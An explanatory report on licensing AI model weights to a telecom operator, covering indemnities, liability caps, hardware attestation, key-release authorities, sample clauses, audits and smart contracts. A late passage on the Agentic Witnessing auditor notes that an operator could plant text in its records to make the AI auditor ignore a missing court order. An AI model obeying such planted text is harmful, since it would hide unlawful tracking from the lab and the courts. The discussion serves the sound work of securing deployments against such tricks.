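An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss, most often the cost of a lawsuit by an outsider. A tracked subscriber might sue the lab as well as the operator, on the grounds that the lab's model did the tracking. Anthropic's terms require a customer to defend the company against claims related to breaches of its usage policy and to pay any judgment. Mistral and OpenAI have similar clauses. Even the template that Bridge and colleagues wrote for customers makes the customer indemnify the supplier for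 prohibited uses, so the telecom operator would struggle to argue that the clause is unusual.

The operator would want an exception for harm that the lab caused. The template by Bridge and colleagues excludes losses to the extent that the supplier's breach caused them. If the lab had promised a classifier that blocks tracking requests and delivered one that didn't work, the two companies might have to share the losses. By contrast, Mistral AI makes customers solely responsible for a model's outputs if they switch off its output filters. Such a term would have little effect in the telecom licence, because the operator can't switch off the classifier without losing the key.

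An indemnity determines only which company ultimately pays. It doesn't stop the subscriber from suing the lab, and it is worthless if the operator has no money. It also applies only if someone brings a claim, and most people can't sue because they never learn that somebody has used a model to reconstruct their movements. Mistral's terms give outsiders no rights under the contract, so a subscriber couldn't enforce a tracking ban in a contract with the same restriction. The lab could give subscribers the right to enforce the ban, but the operator would resist because it has millions of subscribers.

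Insurance helps when the operator owes more than it can easily pay. The lab can require the operator to carry a policy of a certain size and prove each year that it is still in force. But policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and some now exclude claims related to AI. An insurer might pay if a burglar stole the weights but refuse if the operator's managers sold them. Insurance can also weaken deterrence, because the insurer pays part of the sanction. A large deductible, which the operator must pay before the insurer pays anything, would restore some of that deterrence.

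### Harm that damages can't cover

The lab can't collect more from a partner than the partner owns. If the operator set up a subsidiary with $1 million to sign the licence, the $10 million cap would have no effect, and the subsidiary would risk the same $1 million whether it resold a few requests or sold the weights. The lab can ask the parent company to guarantee the subsidiary's debts, but a guarantee doesn't help if the whole group is insolvent.

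Governments can usually pay damages but may be immune from suit. The United States allows contractors to sue it for money over most contracts, but federal law generally forbids agencies to promise open-ended indemnities that Congress hasn't funded. A licensor's standard indemnity may therefore be unenforceable against the Pentagon. NVIDIA has a separate addendum for federal agencies that overrides its ordinary licence where the two conflict. If the alleged misuse is classified, the government may withhold the evidence as a state secret.

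A foreign government can claim immunity in American courts. An exception for commercial activity may cover a software licence, but the law protects much of a state's property from seizure, so the lab could win a judgment and collect nothing. A signed waiver of immunity and an agreement to arbitrate would help, especially if the government has commercial assets abroad.

A leak can cause more harm than any company could pay for. If the weights cost $1 billion to develop and a leak destroyed most of their value, damages capped at $10 million would cover about 1% of the loss. If criminals then used the model to attack hospitals and patients died, money couldn't undo the deaths. Damages are a poor protection for the weights of a very capable model, so the lab has much more reason to spend money on encryption and attestation, which can prevent a leak, than on negotiating a higher cap.

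### Who pays when attestation fails

Suppose somebody steals the weights from the telecom operator's data centre even though every attestation check passed. The cause might be a flaw in the chip, a mistake by the key-release authority, a bug in the approved software or poor security at the site. The lab would want compensation from whoever was responsible, but that party's contract may allow very little.

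The chip maker NVIDIA promises in its licence that a paid product, such as its attestation software, will substantially match its documentation for 30 days after the first delivery. If it doesn't, the remedy is repair, replacement or a refund of unused fees. Apart from that and a limited warranty against malicious code, NVIDIA supplies its products "as-is and with all faults". Its liability normally can't exceed what it received for the product in the previous 12 months. If an operator paid $40,000 for the software in that period and lost weights worth $1 billion, NVIDIA would normally owe at most $40,000. The licence also excludes liability for lost profits.

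The lab may not be able to claim even that, because the operator probably bought the licence and the lab has no contract with NVIDIA. NVIDIA's customers also have to defend it against third-party claims over products that use its software, so if a subscriber sued NVIDIA after a leak, the operator might have to pay for NVIDIA's defence.

NVIDIA's position is understandable because it can't know which models its customers will protect, and a single flaw could expose all of them at once. If it accepted unlimited liability, it would have to charge far more. Still, the lab should treat attestation as a security measure and expect to bear most of the losses if attestation fails.

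Relying on the free version of NVIDIA's attestation cloud suite would be a mistake. NVIDIA (2025) supplies it for research and development without a service-level agreement and forbids its use in production. The ordinary licence limits NVIDIA's liability for free software to $100.

**The key-release authority.** The case for compensation is clearest if the authority sent a key to a machine that failed the checks. A neutral company running the service would have contracts with both sides and could promise to follow the policy exactly, but it couldn't sensibly promise that a chip's evidence is true. If it builds a commercial service on NVIDIA's attestation, it will have little chance of passing the loss on to NVIDIA, whose confidential-computing terms provide that the customer "assumes any and all liability in connection with a Customer Product".

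The authority's fee would be small compared with the value of the weights, so the authority too would want a liability cap. The lab could pay it more to accept a higher cap and insure against its own mistakes. If the lab runs the service itself, it has nobody to claim damages from.

The lab wrote the approved software image, so it bears its own loss if a burglar uses a bug in the serving program to steal the weights. If the operator's engineers knowingly used the same bug, they would break the licence, and the lab could still claim against the operator. If a bug exposed subscribers' data, the operator would have a claim against the lab, unless the licence followed the terms of Mistral AI, which promises that its products will match their documentation but not that they will be secure.

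The partner controls the building where the model runs, so it is in the best position to prevent a physical attack. Mistral requires customers that hold its weights to protect them at least as carefully as their own secrets of similar sensitivity, and to report any leak immediately. A customer that breaches this duty has no cap on its liability. But the duty concerns the customer's care, so a customer that took proper care might owe nothing if a burglar exploited an unknown flaw in the chip.

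The lab could instead make the operator liable for any leak of the operator's copy, regardless of fault. A watermark, a hidden mark in each customer's copy, would show which copy had leaked, and Mistral uses watermarks for this purpose. The lab would then avoid a long argument about the cause. It seems harsh to make an operator pay for a flaw in a chip it didn't design, so a fair version would cap the operator's liability and exclude leaks that began with the lab or the key-release authority.

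### Attestation logs as evidence

Attestation could raise the lab's 50% chance of winning, because a record signed by the hardware is harder to dispute than a file the operator's staff could have edited. American federal courts let a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic system produces accurate records, so the lab may not need a witness to introduce the log. An expert might still have to explain the attestation measurements to the judge.

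How much the log helps depends on the alleged breach. If the lab accused the operator of running the model without the safety classifier, a log showing that every start used the approved software would be strong evidence of innocence for the machines in the log. It wouldn't rule out someone running stolen weights on another machine, since a machine that never requests a key leaves no entry.

A key-release log is almost useless in a tracking case, because the software was the same with or without a court order. Signed records of individual requests would be far more useful, because they could show exactly what the analyst asked and whether the analyst entered a court order number. The operator could also use them to prove that a valid court order authorized a suspicious request.

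In a resale case, a signed count of requests could show that the operator sent far more than its own staff could have. If this raised the lab's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, the expected sanction with yearly audits would rise from $2.4 million to $3.84 million. The lab could then deter resale by auditing only slightly more often than every other year.

Good records can also count against the lab. If they showed that the lab kept renewing the key after receiving its classifier's warnings about 40 tracking requests, a subscriber's lawyer could argue that the lab knew about the harm and did nothing.

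The lab has to preserve the evidence itself, because a lawsuit may begin years after the breach. NVIDIA deletes the attestation data it collects once it no longer needs it for running the service, security or troubleshooting. The lab should store each signed record with the certificates, reference values and revocation lists that applied when it was signed. Otherwise it may be unable to show later that the chip was trustworthy at the time. If a researcher has since found a way to forge evidence from that type of chip, the operator will argue that the old records prove nothing, and the lab will need invoices, access logs or witnesses to support them.

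## Writing a licence that relies on attestation

The telecom licence promises the operator a working model for a year. Unless it also says what happens when a machine fails attestation, the lab could withhold the key for a good technical reason and still be in breach. The simplest solution is to make valid evidence a condition of the lab's duty to supply the key. (This is not the kind of condition that matters in copyright law.) The lab then has no duty to supply the key until the machine passes the check. Once it passes, the lab must supply the key and can't withhold it to press for a higher fee.

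### Sample clauses

An annex should list the reference values that decide whether evidence is valid. NVIDIA's template for recording a deployment is a good example because it gives the version of each component and names who is responsible for it. The telecom licence should add the date of approval and any retirement date. A Weight Custody Manifest could serve as the annex, but only the model's builder and the custodian sign one. The operator would need a separate right to see each new version and object, since the software handles its subscribers' data.

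The following clauses are illustrations for the invented telecom licence. "Authority" means the key-release authority.

1. *Key release.* The Authority shall release the Key to any machine whose Evidence matches the current Annex, and to no other machine.
2. *Effect of evidence.* The parties shall presume from matching Evidence that the machine started the approved software. Either party may prove otherwise.
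3. *Updates.* The Lab shall accept or reject a proposed update within ten working days, or within 48 hours if it repairs a published security flaw.
4. *Retirement.* The Lab may retire an approved version on 60 days' notice, or immediately if a flaw in that version could expose the Weights.
5. *False refusal.* If the Authority refuses matching Evidence, the Lab shall refund twice the daily fee for each day the Model is unavailable. A refusal does not by itself prove a breach by the Operator.
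6. *Revoked certificates.* If a chip maker revokes a certificate, the Authority shall stop releasing the Key to the affected machine within 24 hours. The Operator shall repair or replace the machine within 90 days and owes no fee for the lost capacity during the first 30.

An update shouldn't count as approved just because the lab misses the deadline for reviewing it, since the operator could then get unreviewed software accepted by submitting it at a busy time. It would be safer to make the lab pay the refund for a false refusal, which is twice the daily fee, for each day it is late. For a licence that costs $10 million a year, that is about $55,000 a day, which should be enough to get the lab to review the update.

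The right to retire a version immediately also lets the lab stop the model, since the lab could retire the only version the operator has. The lab should have to send the authority its evidence of the flaw, and pay the same refund if the flaw turns out not to exist.

Retirement deadlines also conflict with version pinning, a customer's right to stay on the version it has tested. The template by Bridge and colleagues has a separate section on version pinning. The parties could pin the weights and let the lab replace the software around them, but the operator would still want to repeat its tests, because new serving software can change the answers slightly.

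That template also has a section on the supplier's insolvency, which is a more serious problem when the weights are encrypted. If the lab went bankrupt, nobody could approve new measurements, and the model might stop working at the next firmware update. The licence could let the authority approve security updates on its own for the rest of the period the operator has paid for.

### Updates and refusals

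An update needs a fixed order of steps, because a machine that changes before the annex does will get no key. Adapting NVIDIA's change-control rules, the parties could proceed as follows:

1. The party that wants the change supplies the new software, and the lab and the operator each measure it on a test machine.
2. If their measurements agree, both sign the new entry in the annex.
3. The authority tests the entry with a harmless key. The new version must receive the key, and a deliberately altered copy must not.
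4. The operator moves its machines over one at a time while both versions remain valid.
5. The authority removes the old version on its retirement date.

In an emergency, the lab may have to stop releasing keys before explaining why. NVIDIA recommends that the parties record who stopped the release, why, what was affected and who may approve the restart.

Refusals will happen even if both sides behave well. NVIDIA expects the system to give a reason for each refusal, so the licence can specify which side bears the lost time for each reason.

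| Reason for the refusal | Who bears the lost time |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't match the annex | Operator, unless the lab is late in reviewing an update |
| An AI chip isn't in its protected mode | Operator |
| Certificates or reference data are out of date | Whoever had to refresh them |
| The key service is down | Lab, which can claim against the authority |
| The chip maker has revoked a certificate | Both, as in the sample clause |

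Any division of the loss is harder to justify when a chip maker revokes a certificate, because neither the lab nor the operator designed the chip. The sample clause gives the lab a reason not to exaggerate the danger and the operator a reason to replace the machine quickly. The 24-hour deadline works only with a limit on the age of any stored certificate data the authority relies on. NVIDIA's terms require companies that store such data for a customer-facing product to publish how often they refresh it.

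### Choosing the key-release authority

NVIDIA's documentation divides the authority's work among three services. One holds the reference values, another checks evidence against them, and a third, the key broker, releases the key. Different parties could run these services, but whoever controls the key broker can do the most damage.

| Authority | Abuse it could commit | Audit it would need |
|---|---|---|
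| Lab | Refuse valid evidence to force a higher fee | The operator compares each refusal with the annex |
| Operator | Release the key to software that lacks the classifier or saves the weights | The lab receives every policy change and key release as it happens |
| Independent custodian | Release or withhold the key by mistake, for a bribe or on a government's orders | Both companies compare the release log with the annex and send test requests that should fail |

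Abuse of the role is most tolerable when it comes from the lab, because the operator notices at once when its model stops, and money can make up for most of the loss. If the operator abuses the role, the lab may notice nothing, and the weights could be on ordinary machines by the time an auditor arrives. The operator is therefore the worst choice for the role, however good the audit is.

An independent custodian has less reason to cheat than either company, but its fee is small compared with what a thief would pay for the weights. The custodian can reduce how much the companies must trust it by running its service in a trusted execution environment. Google has done this in a system for studying how people use its AI products, described in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025). Users' devices upload data only if the key service's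 software appears in a public log, and anyone can rebuild that software from open-source code. An employee who secretly changed the service could not get devices to accept it.

Google's system is in production, so the approach is practical, at least for a company with Google's engineers. The telecom lab could likewise refuse to give its key to a service whose software wasn't in the log. NVIDIA's terms also forbid a company that builds a service on its attestation technology from stopping customers using that technology directly, so as another check, the lab could compare the custodian's decisions with the results it gets from NVIDIA.

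### What auditors can do instead

Once the authority keeps a reliable log of key releases, an auditor can compare the log with the annex and confirm that the listed chips are in the building, instead of spending days examining installed software. It can use the remaining time to check court orders, user accounts and payments.

The extra time matters most when misuse is rare. Suppose five of the operator's 5,000 location requests in a year had no court order. An auditor who checks 1,000 requests at random has about a 67% chance of finding at least one of the five. If attestation frees enough time to check 1,875, the chance rises to about 90%. Both figures assume that the records are complete and that the auditor can recognise a missing order.

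### The Attestable Audits prototype

Trusted hardware can also run part of an audit. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for the case where a developer won't reveal its weights and an auditor won't reveal its test questions. It has three steps:

1. The developer can compress the model inside a trusted execution environment. The hardware signs a statement that links the fingerprints of the original and the compressed version.
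2. The auditor loads the test into a fresh environment and the developer loads the model. The test program releases only an overall score, and a public log receives a signed statement linking the score to that model and that test.
3. When somebody later uses the model, each answer comes with a signed statement that it came from the model with that score.

The researchers ran the prototype on Amazon's servers with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an AI chip. Its rate of toxic answers was similar, at 2.4% compared with 2.6% for the uncompressed model.

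The prototype produced under two tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on the AI chip. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues put the ratio at 21.7, but in their price table that figure is for an ordinary processor without the protected environment. They expect a version on protected AI chips to reduce the overhead to about five times.

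Cost is therefore probably a temporary problem. Having to trust the hardware's maker is a more lasting problem for everybody. The score may also be misleading if the developer tests a compressed model but deploys the full one, since the two can behave differently.

The telecom licence could use this design when the lab updates the safety classifier. An independent auditor would write a secret set of tracking requests, and the new classifier would have to block an agreed share of them before its measurement entered the annex. Keeping the requests secret would prevent the lab from training the classifier on them and the operator from learning which wordings get through.

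### Checking usage records without exposing them

A similar check might examine what the operator did with the model. This is an inference from the prototype's design, because Schnabl and colleagues tested models, not customers' records.

If the approved software stores encrypted prompts and answers for an auditor, an agreed audit program could hold the decryption key instead of a person. The program would run in a trusted execution environment in the operator's building, find the location requests and compare them with the operator's court orders. The lab would receive a signed count of the requests that had no matching order, but none of the prompts.

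Google's system does something close to this. An AI model summarises each upload inside the protected environment, and only totals come out, with random noise added to hide any one upload's contribution. The decryption keys also expire, so the telecom operator could use the same method to make its records unreadable once the retention period ends. But the noise could also hide a single unlawful search, so the method is better suited to detecting widespread misuse than misuse by one analyst.

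*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes an AI auditor that reads private files and answers a limited number of questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Rowstron tested it on the code behind 21 research papers. When the questioner was given the wrong paper, the system correctly concluded every time that the code didn't match. This shows that it can spot a complete mismatch, but detecting an analyst's disguised tracking request would be much harder. The experiment also only simulated the trusted hardware and sent data to an outside company's AI model.

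The limit on questions protects a large database better than it protects any one person in it. Each answer has four possible values and reveals at most two bits, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so a lab that chose its questions carefully could extract two numbers. To prevent this, the telecom licence should fix the questions in advance.

An operator could also cheat by planting text in its records that causes the AI auditor to ignore a missing order. Rowstron accepts this risk because the planted text leaves signed evidence that the other side can use in a legal claim. The operator could also leave records out. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using network taps to record what the hardware does. The company under inspection keeps the readable data, and the inspector immediately gets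 signed fingerprints of it, so the inspector could detect later changes. For the telecom licence, someone would have to stop the operator from routing traffic around the tap.

A private count would be worth trying as a first filter before a human auditor investigates.

### Whether code can replace the contract

In the 1990s the cryptographer Nick Szabo coined the term "smart contract" for promises that software carries out automatically. He described the vending machine as an early ancestor, because it hands over a drink when it receives the coins, and the buyer and seller need neither trust nor a court. It works because breaking it open costs more than the coins inside are worth. Key release is similar, except that evidence rather than coins triggers the release, but the weights may be worth $1 billion and the machine that holds them is in the customer's own building.

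In *Contracts Ex Machina*, Werbach and Cornell (2017) argue that smart contracts won't replace contract law, because the two have different purposes. Smart contracts are meant to guarantee performance in advance, while contract law settles grievances afterwards. In a passage that Bushansky (2026) quotes in *Smart Contracts*, they write that smart contracts "make enforcement unavoidable." Unavoidable enforcement is a benefit only if the parties foresaw every case in which the code would act.

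From the late 1980s onwards, the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore studied contracts that can't cover every case because some events are too hard to describe beforehand. When such an event occurs, the parties have to renegotiate, and if they can't agree, whoever controls the asset decides what happens. In the telecom licence, whoever controls the key has this power over the model.

An emergency shows the difference between a written rule and code. Suppose a hiker is lost in a snowstorm at two in the morning, and the police ask the operator to locate the hiker from phone-mast records. American law lets phone companies disclose location data to the authorities without a court order when someone's life is in danger. The licence forbids tracking without a court order and makes no exception for emergencies, though both companies would have agreed to one if they had thought of it.

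If only the contract enforces the rule, the analyst runs the search and the operator tells the lab in the morning. The operator has technically broken the licence, but the lab does not want to punish it. People often choose not to enforce a term. *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart* (Levy, 2017) criticises smart contracts for resting on too narrow a view of what law does, and *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (Sklaroff) makes the related objection that automation removes flexibility that the parties value.

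If the approved software requires a court order number, an analyst looking for a lost hiker without a court order can't run the search unless they make up a number. If they do, the hiker is found, but the log now contains what looks like deliberate fraud.

The lab could add an emergency option. Once two employees confirmed that a life was at risk, the software would answer, and the auditor would review the case within a few days. A dishonest analyst could misuse the option, but only with a colleague's help, and every use would be recorded. The option seems clearly better than a rule without exceptions.

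The emergency option accepts only one number at a time, however, and in a flood, rescuers might need to find every phone in a valley. Someone needs the authority to approve that search the same night. If the lab had it, the lab could demand extra money while people were in danger, and an operator that expected this would hesitate to build its emergency services around the model. The licence could instead give the decision to an on-call official at the key-release authority and leave any dispute about payment until later.

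Programmers can add such overrides to smart contracts, but an override hands the decision back to a person. The parties then need a contract with rules on how that person should decide and who pays for a mistake.

### Choosing the mix

For each kind of breach, the lab can decide how much to rely on code by asking whether anyone could undo the breach, whether the lab would find out about it, and whether the lab could make the operator pay.

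| Breach | Could anyone undo it? | Would the lab find out? | Could it make the operator pay? | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights | No | Perhaps only when a copy appears | A small part of the loss | Encryption and attestation |
| Reselling access | Mostly, with money | Often, with audits and test purchases | Usually | Contract and audits |
| Tracking without an order | No | Seldom, without good records | Perhaps, if the licence fixes a sum | Order checks, protected records and audits |

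Preventing a breach that nobody can undo is worth some false refusals. The operator can recover from a day without the model more easily than the lab can from the theft of its weights. But a false refusal can also do permanent harm, as in the case of the lost hiker, so this reasoning supports strict checks on the software and more flexible ones on individual requests.

When money can repair the harm from a breach, the licence needs little technical control if the lab would probably discover the breach, and the contract can leave the operator free to run its business. If the lab would probably not discover it, better records are more useful than a larger penalty.

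Some partners can't or won't pay. A small company can provide a bank guarantee or a deposit, but a government that is immune from suit may also have the skill to extract the weights from the hardware. If theft or misuse of the model could lead to deaths, a licensor dealing with such a partner would do better to keep the weights on its own servers or license a less capable model.
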